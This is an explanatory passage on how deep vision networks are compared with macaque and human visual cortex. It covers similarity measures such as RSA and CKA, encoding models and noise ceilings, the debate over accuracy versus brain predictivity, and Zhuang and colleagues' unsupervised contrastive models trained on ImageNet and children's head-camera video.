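Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2024 and 2025 that these comparisons have a more basic bias. A network may compute several features equally reliably, but some can account for much more of the variance in its activity than others. Simple features and those learned early tend to account for most of it. RSA, CKA and similar measures depend mostly on the directions with the most variance, so they can miss computations that the network needs.

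The bias can be large. Suppose a layer represents an easy feature with variance 10 and a hard one with variance 1, each on its own unit. Linear CKA between this layer and one that represents only the easy feature is still 0.995. If two layers instead share the hard feature but have unrelated easy ones, their CKA is only 0.01.

Experiments on trained networks give similar results. Davari and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ding and colleagues, who removed the low-variance directions from a representation. Linear probes became significantly less accurate, but CKA hardly changed. If the visual cortex also devotes most of its variance to simple features, a network could match its geometry well without doing the harder parts of object recognition in the same way.

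CCA gives every direction equal weight, which isn't a good solution because some low-variance directions are only noise, especially in recordings. Variance is an imperfect guide to importance, but a researcher who ignores it needs another way to decide which directions matter, such as a lesion or a behavioural test.

### Testing the measures on known differences

Since every measure has faults, researchers have begun to test them on cases where they know something about the right answer. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They sorted the models into families by design and by whether the training used labels. A good measure, they reasoned, should give higher scores within families than between them. They quantified this with

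$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores.

| Measure | Adjustment allowed before comparing | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | None | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | None | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairing of single units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 2.96 |
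| Linear regression | Any linear map of one system | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Linear maps of both systems | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Linear maps of both systems | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a mapping, those that allowed more flexible mappings were worse at separating the families. RSA, CKA and soft matching could even separate convolutional networks trained with labels from those trained without. These three measures are therefore sensitive to design and training, but the differences they detect may not matter for what the networks can do. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the more flexible measures are weaker or reflect information that all the families share.

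Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on the brain, using fMRI responses of ten visual regions to 1,000 images in four people. They checked whether regions separated by more processing stages were less similar. RSA and linear CKA recovered the order of the regions best. Soft matching did best among the measures that fit a mapping, and those with looser mappings did worse. They left out both versions of CCA because there were far more voxels than images, which inflated the scores, as expected from Kornblith and colleagues' proof.

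Combining the measures raised $d'$ for the networks to 12.42. The method strengthens links on which several measures agree and weakens the others, so some of this increase results from the method itself. In the combined result, the convolutional networks and transformers trained without labels formed one group.

Another approach compares only which images are close together, and it can give a different result from CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that distorting every distance in one system while preserving their order leaves each image's nearest neighbours unchanged but can bring CKA close to zero.

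*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) uses a neighbour-based measure called information imbalance. To compute it from system A to system B, they find each image's nearest neighbour in A, look up that neighbour's rank by distance in B, average the ranks over all images, and multiply by $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of images. With 1,000 images and an average rank of 50, the result is 0.1. A value near 0 means that A predicts B's neighbours well, and a value near 1 means that it predicts them no better than chance. Unlike CKA, the measure can differ between the two directions, which can reveal that one layer contains information the other lacks.

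Mahaut and Baroni compared four large vision models and found that layers at similar relative depths were usually the most alike. The late layers of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, predicted the neighbours in most other models better than those models predicted DINOv2's. To see what information might account for this, they labelled images by simple properties such as texture and colour warmth. In early layers, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared such a property with it, compared with 15% by chance. The share fell sharply in the late layers of the two models trained to classify images, but stayed high in DINOv2 and in a model trained to predict the next pixel. The four models also differ in size and design, so training to classify may not be the only cause of the drop.

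## Predicting neurons from network activity

RSA and CKA give a single score for how similar a whole layer is to a whole brain area, so they can't show whether a network accounts for any particular neuron. An encoding model can, because it predicts each neuron's responses separately. Most rankings of networks as models of the ventral stream use these predictions.

### Fitting an encoding model

The standard procedure has six steps:

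1. Show the same images to the animal and the network, and average each neuron's firing rate over repeated showings.
2. Record the activations $x$ of one layer for each image. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Set some images aside for testing. On the others, find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ for each neuron that bring $w \cdot x + b$ close to its response $y$.
4. Predict the neuron's responses to the test images and correlate the predictions with the recorded responses.
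5. Divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any model could reach given the noise in the recordings.
6. Take the median over neurons. The result is the network's neural predictivity.

As with linear probes, a layer with more units than there are training images can fit almost anything, so ordinary regression would reproduce the noise in the training responses and predict new images badly. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty on large weights, so that it minimises

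$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Partial least squares instead finds a few weighted sums of the units that vary most closely with the neural responses, and uses only those sums as predictors.

Researchers call the fitted function the mapping. Its form matters because a flexible mapping can partly make up for a poor network. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, each neuron's mapping could read from only one position in the layer, so it couldn't combine information from across the image that the network hadn't already combined. The mapping runs only from network to neurons, so whether the neurons can predict the network's units has to be tested separately.

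Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks, ranks networks by neural predictivity and agreement with primate behaviour. Its IT benchmark uses recordings from 168 sites in two macaques, taken during an experiment with 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used 2,560 of these images. They fitted a linear regression on 90% of them, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times.

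Researchers also have to choose which layer of the network to use. Picking the layer that best predicts the test responses inflates the score, just as picking a unit's preferred class inflates its selectivity index. Gokce and Schrimpf chose layers this way, but they also tested the networks on data that Brain-Score keeps private. The two sets of scores correlated almost perfectly, so the ranking of the networks is probably reliable.

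### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same image, so even a perfect model can't predict the recordings exactly. Suppose that the response on each trial is a signal $s$, which is always the same for a given image, plus independent noise. Across images, the signal has variance $\sigma_s^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. Averaging over $n$ trials divides the noise variance by $n$. A perfect model would predict $s$, and the correlation between $s$ and the averaged responses is

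$$NC = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

Nobody can observe $s$ directly, but repeated trials make it possible to estimate the ceiling. Researchers split the trials at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across images. Each average contains only $n/2$ trials, so its noise variance is $2\sigma_\eta^2/n$, and the correlation underestimates the reliability of the full average. The Spearman–Brown correction adjusts for this:

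$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

A split-half correlation of 0.60 becomes 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Substituting $r_{\text{half}} = \sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + 2\sigma_\eta^2/n)$ into the formula gives $r_{\text{full}} = NC^2$. So 0.75 is the largest share of the variance a model could explain, and the highest possible correlation is its square root, 0.87.

Researchers often treat the corrected reliability itself as the maximum correlation, according to work cited in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026). In this example, that mistake would turn a raw correlation of 0.50 into 0.67 instead of 0.58.

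On the IT benchmark, which has a ceiling of 0.82, a raw correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.50/0.82 = 0.61. Explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the network explains about 37% of the explainable variance, not 61%.

The ceiling corrects only for noise in the test responses. In the V4 study with the single-position mapping, the stimulus accounted for an average of 32% of the variance in a neuron's response to a single showing. The researchers repeated each test image about 50 times, so a neuron with this average value would have a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.32/(0.32 + 0.68/50)} = 0.98$. The best network reached a mean correlation of 0.41, so noise in the test responses explains very little of the shortfall. Noise in the training responses could explain more of it, because the monkeys saw most training images only once and this noise makes the fitted weights less accurate.

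### How accurate are the ceilings?

Maier and colleagues examined the common ways of estimating the ceiling, using algebra, simulations, and recordings from fMRI and EEG, which measures voltage on the scalp. The split-half method is accurate if there are enough images and the signal and noise level stay the same from trial to trial. With few images and a weak signal, it tends to overestimate the ceiling, because researchers set negative estimates to zero but keep those that are too high by chance, so the errors don't cancel.

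The signal may also change between trials, for instance because an image has become familiar. The split-half estimate of the ceiling is then too low, which makes every model look better than it is. The error shrinks roughly as $1/n$.

The problem is worse in experiments where each person watches a film once and researchers treat different people as repeated trials. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues introduced a method for such data that predicts one person's responses from those of the others and extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. Maier and colleagues found that this method can underestimate the ceiling, which may explain why studies often report models scoring above it.

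When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised one. If 0.82 were such a bound, the network above would score between 0.50 and 0.61. They did not test the estimators on electrode recordings, which the macaque benchmarks use.

### Object recognition and IT

By the early 2010s, there were good models of V1 neurons, but attempts to predict the responses of V4 and IT neurons had had limited success. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) tried an indirect approach in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They looked for networks that were good at recognising objects, then tested whether those networks also predicted neural responses.

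They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed 5,760 images for 100 milliseconds each. The images showed objects from eight categories, such as faces, chairs and boats, on unrelated backgrounds. The objects varied so much in position, size and pose that simple features were not enough to recognise them.

Yamins and colleagues then generated thousands of convolutional networks with one to three layers and random filter weights. The networks differed in 57 design parameters, such as the number of layers and the size of the receptive fields. For each network, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could classify objects from the network's outputs, and how well a linear regression on the same outputs predicted responses at the IT sites.

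| How the researchers selected networks | Networks | Correlation between accuracy and IT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,016 | 0.55 |
| For accuracy | 2,043 | 0.78 |
| For IT prediction | 1,876 | 0.80 |

The best networks selected for accuracy predicted IT as well as networks selected for IT prediction did. Accuracy correlated far more strongly with IT prediction than any single design parameter did.

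None of these small networks came close to human accuracy, so Yamins and colleagues combined several specialised networks into a larger one, choosing the design for its accuracy on a separate set of objects. The larger network had four layers and 1,250 outputs, and it recognised the test objects about as accurately as people did. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site (a normalised correlation of about 0.70), almost twice as much variance as the best comparison model explained. The comparison models included raw pixels, models of V1 and V2, and HMAX, an earlier model of the ventral stream. Across the comparison models and the versions of the new network, recognition accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.87.

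Many IT neurons prefer particular categories, so Yamins and colleagues tested whether category information alone could predict the neurons' responses as well as the network did. They used the correct category labels as predictors. The labels predicted the responses better than chance but much worse than the network did, so the network must also have captured differences between images of the same category.

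They also compared distance tables, as in RSA, after fitting the network to the IT sites. The match was close to the limit set by noise in the recordings, and the fitted model still captured the geometry of IT for categories left out of the regression. Fitting the network to each site first makes this an easier test than comparing the raw distances.

Yamins and colleagues concluded that evolution and development may have shaped IT by selecting for object recognition. Their results partly support this, because selecting networks for recognition was enough to find ones that predict IT well. But they didn't select any networks for a different task, so the experiment can't show that recognition is the only goal that leads to IT-like responses.

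### Matching layers to areas

Yamins and colleagues selected their network only for its final performance, yet its middle layers also resembled the cortex. The second-to-last layer explained 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, more than the top or bottom layer and more than the V2 model (34.1%). Category labels explained almost nothing in V4, so category information can't account for this match. Each layer predicted IT neurons better than the one before.

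*Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* also found this order. Layers in the first half of an object-classification network predicted V4 better than later layers did, while the later layers were better at predicting IT.

Such a match could reflect receptive field size, because receptive fields grow with depth in both systems. The V4 study with the single-position mapping addressed this by adjusting the size of the input images separately for each network and brain area. In most networks, V4 neurons still matched a deeper layer than V1 neurons did. V1 and V4 matched the same layer in the untrained network, so the architecture alone doesn't produce this order. They also matched the same layer in networks trained on a few of the tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles. For several other tasks, deeper layers predicted the neurons about as well as earlier ones, so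 choosing a single best layer isn't very informative.

That study's best network explained 12.5% of the explainable variance in V4, compared with 51.7% for Yamins and colleagues. The two experiments differ in ways that could affect these figures. Yamins and colleagues recorded multi-unit activity and used computer-generated objects from eight categories, while the later study recorded well-isolated single neurons, used varied photographs, and used the more restrictive mapping. Comparing percentages between datasets is therefore risky, even after correcting for noise.

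A network may also predict an area well without a matching hierarchy. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, a network that predicted V1 to V4 jointly through a single chain of layers learned a hierarchy, but a network with a separate branch for each area did not. The correspondence between layers and areas could therefore arise partly because most networks have a single chain of layers.

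### Do more accurate networks predict neurons better?

Networks have become far more accurate since 2014, but their predictions of neurons have not improved as much. An early analysis of Brain-Score data found an overall correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on ImageNet and prediction of IT, but the relationship was already weaker among the best networks.

Gokce and Schrimpf tested the effect of scale by training more than 600 networks from scratch. They varied the design, the size, and the number of training images, from one per category up to the full dataset. They then fitted curves to the normalised scores:

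$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. Increasing it from $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ operations raises the neural score from 0.39 to 0.42 and the behavioural score from 0.30 to 0.39. According to the first curve, no amount of computation would raise the neural score above 0.48. Scale improved the score for IT more than the scores for V1 and V2, and adding training images helped more than adding parameters.

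The second curve approaches perfect agreement with behaviour, but extremely slowly. A score of 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported a decline instead of a plateau. They first found, in public Brain-Score results on three sets of IT recordings, that networks had become worse at predicting IT as their ImageNet accuracy increased. They found the same trend testing 135 networks on recordings from face-selective regions of IT in two monkeys. One of their examples looks more like a plateau, though, because a network with 74.3% ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%.

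Each monkey in these recordings saw only 14 images, but at many positions, which revealed the parts of each image that drove the neurons. The neurons responded to faces, other objects, and parts of the scene associated with faces. In one of the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background.

Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to classify images and to rely on the parts of each image that people find most useful for recognising the object. These networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks in all three sets of recordings. A network can therefore be highly accurate on ImageNet without predicting IT less well, although 95 neurons and 28 images are limited evidence for a general claim. Linsley, Feng and Serre later made the broader argument in *Better artificial intelligence does not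 mean better models of biology* (2025).

### Comparing decisions instead of responses

A regression score gives a network credit for predicting any part of a neuron's response, including parts that are irrelevant to recognition. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compared only the information that separates categories. They used the 3,200 images from the experiment behind Brain-Score's IT benchmark and followed these steps:

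1. Take two categories, such as cars and planes, and reduce each system's responses to 25 dimensions.
2. In each system, find the axis that best separates the two categories.
3. Record where each image falls on this axis, which shows how car-like or plane-like it is for that system.
4. Correlate these positions between the two systems, separately for the cars and for the planes, and correct for noise.
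5. Average the results over all pairs of categories.

Two systems can both classify every image correctly and still get a low score, if they differ on which cars look most like planes.

With V4 and IT neurons combined, the two monkeys' scores correlated at 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was only 0.29. The more accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. Networks trained on larger datasets did no better, averaging 0.24.

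The gap between monkeys and networks is hard to measure precisely with only two animals and 100 neurons from each. The monkeys' agreement was also lower for IT alone, at 0.41. Qian and colleagues also used only the layer just before each network's output, whereas Linsley and colleagues used whichever layer predicted the neurons best. The final layers of a very accurate network may be specialised for ImageNet's categories, and an earlier layer might be more similar to IT. If so, the choice of layer would account for part of the decline.

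### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which networks each group tested. Yamins and colleagues started with networks that were barely better than chance, and Gokce and Schrimpf included some trained on one image per category. Across a range this wide, accuracy separates networks that have learned useful features from those that have not. But Linsley and colleagues and Qian and colleagues mostly tested networks that were already good at classifying ImageNet. Differences in accuracy among good networks may depend on details that have little to do with the visual cortex. Huang and colleagues have shown that a network's representations can change greatly while its outputs stay almost the same.

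The choice of images and neurons is a less complete explanation. The face-selective neurons that Linsley and colleagues used might be unusual, but Linsley and colleagues also found a decline in the public Brain-Score data, where Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their own networks under controlled conditions, while Linsley and colleagues compared existing networks, which differ in design, training data and training method as well as accuracy. A decline among existing networks therefore doesn't show that improving a given network's accuracy would make it worse at predicting IT.

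The results on behaviour seem to conflict as well. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study, more accurate networks agreed better with primate behaviour, but in Qian and colleagues' study, their decisions were less similar to those of monkeys. Gokce and Schrimpf compared the networks' patterns of confusion between objects with choices that primates actually made. Qian and colleagues inferred decisions from the neurons of monkeys that were only viewing the images, and a monkey may not use the axis that best separates two categories when making a choice.

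Some measures of behaviour also favour accurate networks automatically. Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images beyond what chance would produce, can't exceed

$$\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between their accuracies. If a person is right 95% of the time and a network 65%, the limit is 0.45. If the network improves to 90%, the limit rises to 0.90. Qian and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why earlier studies using kappa found that networks trained on more data behaved more like people. Gokce and Schrimpf used a different measure, so it is unclear whether their result has the same problem.

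## Zhuang et al. (2021): networks trained without labels and tested on macaque cortex

Most networks that predict IT well learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.2 million labelled images. Infants receive far fewer labels, and macaques don't learn the names of objects at all. A network trained on labels may describe the adult visual cortex accurately, but it can't explain how the cortex develops. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, tested whether networks trained without labels could predict the same neurons as well as networks trained with them. The best earlier evidence suggested that they could not.

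### The earlier case for labels

In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 model representations with IT. They used RSA on 96 colour images of isolated objects, with fMRI data from people and, for 92 of the images, single-cell recordings from monkeys. Some models were sets of visual features designed by engineers, and others, such as HMAX, imitated the ventral stream. Another was AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet's labels.

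In both species, IT separates animate from inanimate objects and groups human faces with animal faces, even when the faces look quite different. None of the unsupervised models did either of these things. AlexNet came closest, and its last layers almost reached the noise ceiling for human IT, although its categories were less distinct than those in the brain.

To close the remaining gap, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then trained linear classifiers on AlexNet's features to separate animate from inanimate objects, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies. A weighted combination of these classifiers' outputs and the network's layers fully explained the human data, including for images not used in the fitting. The same procedure failed with 27 of the other models, so their features apparently lacked something that reweighting could not supply. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded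 that explaining IT probably requires features learned from category labels.

However, besides learning from labels, AlexNet was deeper than most of the other models and had learned from far more images. Two of the older models had also learned from labels, but from only 884 images, and they failed along with the unsupervised ones. The study therefore couldn't separate the effect of labels from the effects of depth and the amount of training data. To do that, researchers need to keep the network's design and training images the same and change only the training objective.

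### Training objectives without labels

Zhuang and colleagues took this approach. Their standard design was ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry activations past some layers. They trained it with a range of objectives. Several use an embedding, a short list of numbers that the network computes for each image.

| Objective | What the training rewards |
|---|---|
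| Autoencoder | Rebuilding the image from a compressed or sparse code |
| PredNet | Predicting the next frame of a video |
| Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) | Predicting the embedding of one part of the input from other parts |
| Relative position | Working out how two patches of an image were arranged |
| Colourisation | Predicting the colours of a grey photograph |
| Depth prediction | Estimating the distance to each visible surface |
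| Deep clustering | Predicting an image's cluster, where the clusters come from the network's own features |
| Instance recognition | Picking out the original of an altered image from all the training images |
| SimCLR | Matching two altered versions of an image within a batch of others |
| Contrastive multiview coding (CMC) | Matching different kinds of information about one image, such as its brightness and its colour |
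| Local aggregation | Moving an image's embedding towards its closest neighbours and away from other nearby images |

In the lecture *Unsupervised Models of the Visual System*, Yamins (2025), the paper's senior author, sorts these objectives into families. The first three resemble autoencoders, the next three are missing-data tasks, and the rest are contrastive. PredNet is a recurrent network with its own design, so its results may reflect that design as well as its objective.

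Reconstruction trains a network to reproduce pixels accurately, whether or not they help to identify anything. Suppose a bird covers 1,000 of the 50,000 pixels in a photograph, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Leaving out the bird, at an error of 0.5 per pixel, adds 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 to the squared error. Making the rest of the picture too bright by 0.1 adds 49,000 × 0.01 = 490. Correcting the background therefore reduces the error more than representing the bird does. Next-frame prediction has a similar weakness, because most of the next frame looks like the current one.

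In a missing-data task, the network receives only part of the information in an image and has to predict the rest. In colourisation, for example, it has to predict the colours. A network that can colour a banana yellow has probably learned something about bananas, but it can colour grass and sky using texture alone. This fits Bau and colleagues' finding that such networks had relatively few object detectors.

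### Instance recognition

Contrastive objectives reward a network for giving similar embeddings to different versions of the same image and different embeddings to different images. The network doesn't have to reproduce anything. Instance recognition is one of the simplest contrastive objectives, because it treats every training image as its own class.

During training, the program alters an image, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. The network converts the altered image into an embedding $v$ of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. A memory holds a similar embedding $v_j$ for each of the $n$ training images, averaged over recent passes through the data. The probability that the altered image came from image $i$ is

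$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(v_j \cdot v/\tau)}$$

This is a softmax, a function that turns a list of similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. The dot product $v_i \cdot v$ is larger when the two embeddings point in similar directions, and the temperature $\tau$ determines how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is $-\log P(i \mid v)$ for the correct image.

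If a memory holds only three images, whose similarities to $v$ are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, then with $\tau = 0.1$ the exponents are 9, 5 and 1, and the first image has a probability of 0.98. With $\tau = 1$, its probability is only 0.47, so the network would have to separate the embeddings much further to reach the same probability.

The denominator prevents the network from minimizing the loss by giving every image the same embedding, which would work if the loss only measured similarity between versions of the same image. Identical embeddings for all 1.2 million images would give each image a probability of one in 1.2 million and a loss of about 14 (the natural logarithm of 1.2 million). To reduce the loss, the network has to spread the embeddings out.

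The choice of alterations still brings in human knowledge. The designers decided that a cropped or recoloured photograph of a dog should count as the same image, so a network that learns to ignore these changes has partly learned what they consider irrelevant. People also chose ImageNet's photographs because they show particular kinds of object, and that selection remains when the labels are removed.

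### Local aggregation

Instance recognition pushes apart two photographs of the same breed of dog, just as it pushes apart a dog and a lorry. Zhuang, Zhai and Yamins (2019), in *Local Aggregation for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Embeddings*, introduced an objective that lets similar images stay together. For each image, it finds two sets of neighbours among the stored embeddings:

- The background neighbours $B$ are images whose embeddings lie nearby.
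- The close neighbours $C$ are images that a clustering procedure places in the same group as the current image.

The probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members, using the softmax above. The loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{P(C \cap B \mid v)}{P(B \mid v)}$$

where $C \cap B$ contains the close neighbours that are also background neighbours. The full objective adds a penalty on large network weights.

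If $P(C \cap B \mid v)$ is 0.2 and $P(B \mid v)$ is 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and the loss is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. If training then moves the image closer to its close neighbours, so that $P(C \cap B \mid v)$ rises to 0.4 while $P(B \mid v)$ stays at 0.5, the loss falls to $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. The loss would fall by the same amount if the other nearby images moved away, so that $P(B \mid v)$ dropped to 0.25 while $P(C \cap B \mid v)$ stayed at 0.2.

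Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio, so images outside $B$ don't affect the loss directly. The network learns mostly from difficult comparisons, such as those between a wolf and a husky with similar embeddings.

The network's own embedding determines the neighbours used to train it. At the start, these neighbours reflect little more than crude similarities in colour and texture. But if they are somewhat better than chance, training on them can improve the embedding, which then gives better neighbours. *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (Ramjee, 2021), a set of course slides about the 2021 paper, describes a check on this process. Zhuang and colleagues measured how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its ImageNet class, and found that the share rose during training. They used the labels only for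 this measurement.

The resulting groups did not always match ImageNet's classes. Trombones, for example, formed at least two separate clusters, so a classifier that relied on nearby images did badly on them. Ramjee notes that even when an image's neighbours belonged to the wrong class, they were usually related to it in meaning. Classifying the image by those neighbours counts as an error on ImageNet, but grouping them together could still be a reasonable way to organise what the network has seen.

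### From the network to the neurons

The recordings came from earlier experiments on macaques. The V1 data are single neurons' responses to natural images. The V4 and IT data come from the collection used for Brain-Score's IT benchmark. The V1 data differ from the others in images and recording method, so comparing networks within an area is safer than comparing scores between areas.

Zhuang and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each neuron with a regularised linear regression. Their mapping separates where a neuron looks from which features it responds to. Each neuron has a spatial mask $m^s$, with one weight for each position in the layer, and a channel mask $m^c$, with one weight for each channel. If $a(x,y,c)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x,y)$, the predicted response is

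$$\hat r = \sum_{x,y} m^s(x,y)\sum_c m^c(c)\,a(x,y,c)$$

apart from a possible constant offset. The masks greatly reduce the number of weights. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 256 channels has 50,176 units, so an ordinary regression would need 50,176 weights for each neuron. The masks need only 196 + 256 = 452.

The saving limits what the model can fit, because each neuron must use the same mixture of channels at every position. For example, an IT neuron might respond to an eye above a mouth, while the layer has separate eye and mouth channels. The masks can cover both positions and select both channels, but they then also predict a response to a mouth above an eye. To predict the neuron well, the network needs a channel that already responds to the correct arrangement. This makes the test somewhat stricter than a regression with a free weight for every unit.

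The researchers scored each network by its median noise-corrected correlation over neurons. The charts in Yamins's lecture use each network's best layer for each area, which could inflate the scores, as explained earlier. Because every network has the same choice of layers, any inflation should affect comparisons between objectives less than estimates of how close each one comes to the ceiling.

The reference points were an untrained ResNet-18, which shows how much a network can predict from its design alone, and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's labels, which shows what supervised training adds.

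### Which objectives matched the cortex

The contrastive networks predicted the responses of neurons in V1, V4 and IT about as well as the supervised network did. Zhuang and colleagues describe the contrastive networks as equalling or exceeding the accuracy of models from the best supervised methods of the time. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) summarises the result as parity with supervised training in all three areas.

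Other objectives did worse, especially beyond V1. According to Yamins, the autoencoder predicted only V1 well, while CPC predicted V1 well and V4 and IT reasonably well. The missing-data tasks gave better predictions of V4 and IT than the autoencoder did, but none produced a network that was good at both predicting IT and recognizing objects. So a network trained without labels models IT well only if its objective makes it learn useful features.

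The V1 result is less surprising than the IT result. Neurons in V1 respond to edges and fine patterns, which a network must also represent to rebuild an image or predict a video frame. Predicting V1 well is therefore weak evidence that a training objective could produce the later stages of the ventral stream.

The researchers also tested how well a linear classifier or regression could read an object's category, position and size from each network. IT neurons carry information about all three. The contrastive networks did better than the other unsupervised networks on all of these tests. Their improvement on position is somewhat unexpected, because cropping moves an object around the image and the objective rewards the network for ignoring such changes.

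In 2014, Yamins and colleagues varied the design of networks and found a relationship between object recognition and IT prediction. These tests extend that finding by varying the training objective instead. Objectives that led to poor recognition also led to poor predictions of IT. Recognition accuracy was again a useful guide to neural predictivity, although the contrastive networks were not trained to recognise categories.

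#### The order of the layers

Zhuang and colleagues predicted the neurons' responses from each layer separately to test whether the order of the layers matched the order of areas in the cortex. In both the contrastive networks and the supervised network, early layers best predicted V1, middle layers V4 and later layers IT.

The V4 study with the single-position mapping suggests that this order depends on training as well as architecture. Contrastive and supervised training both produced it here, so it doesn't depend on labels, and it isn't a reason to prefer contrastive training.

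#### What parity with supervised training means

The result undermines the conclusion that a good model of IT requires category labels, but it doesn't directly contradict what Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte measured. They tested whether each model's distances between images showed the same category clusters as IT, whereas Zhuang and colleagues fitted weights to predict individual neurons' responses. After this fitting, a network could predict the neurons well even if its own category clusters were less distinct than IT's.

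Two networks can also have the same median correlation but make different errors or do well on different neurons. In Wu and colleagues' later comparison of similarity measures, linear regression was much worse than RSA at separating families of vision models. Contrastive and supervised networks could therefore have scored equally partly because the measure was insensitive. It was still sensitive enough to separate contrastive training from reconstruction, so the differences between the unsupervised objectives may be more informative than the tie with supervised training.

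Networks trained with labels and networks trained without them get similar scores, so the scores don't show that the brain learns by a contrastive objective. Mazzoni and colleagues had faced the same problem with the parietal cortex, where two learning rules produced similar units. Infants don't receive a million labels, which is a reason to prefer the unsupervised account, but that reason doesn't come from the neural data.

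### Training on a child's view

ImageNet is a poor substitute for an infant's visual experience, even without its labels. It contains separate photographs of many objects, mostly well framed. An infant sees fewer objects, often from awkward angles, in a continuous stream of similar views. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also trained networks on SAYCam, a set of videos from head-mounted cameras worn by three children. The recordings cover ages 6 to 32 months, at about two hours a week.

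To use the video, they extended local aggregation into a method called Video Instance Embedding (VIE):

1. Sample frames from a short video, using different sequence lengths and gaps between frames.
2. Pass single frames through a static pathway, a ResNet-18, and sequences of 16 frames through a dynamic pathway, a version of ResNet-18 whose filters also extend over time.
3. Train each pathway to bring a video's embedding closer to its close neighbours and separate it from its background neighbours, as in local aggregation.

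The embedding of a whole video is the average over different samples of its frames, rescaled to length 1:

$$e = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi_\theta(f)]}{\left\|\mathbb{E}_\rho[\phi_\theta(f)]\right\|}$$

where $f$ is a sample of frames, $\phi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}_\rho$ is the average over the sampling procedure $\rho$. This gives the network a reason to treat different moments in a video as related. If a child walks around a chair, for example, the sampled frames show it from several sides. Cropping a single photograph can't do this, because a crop never reveals the back of the chair.

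Zhuang and colleagues compared VIE with two other ways of learning from SAYCam. One was ordinary local aggregation on still frames. The other was PredNet, which also uses information about time but is trained to predict the next frame. VIE predicted the responses of macaque neurons better than either. Its advantage over local aggregation is especially useful evidence that information about time helps, because both methods used the same children's recordings and closely related objectives.

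The network trained on SAYCam predicted neural responses less well than those trained on ImageNet. Ramjee describes the gap as small but statistically significant, and suggests that it may be due to limitations in the video or in VIE itself. Yamins claims on one slide that training on head-camera video matches or exceeds training on ImageNet, but acknowledges the gap on another slide in the same lecture. Konkle and Alvarez describe the predictions as weaker but generally maintained, which seems fairer than the claim on Yamins's first slide.

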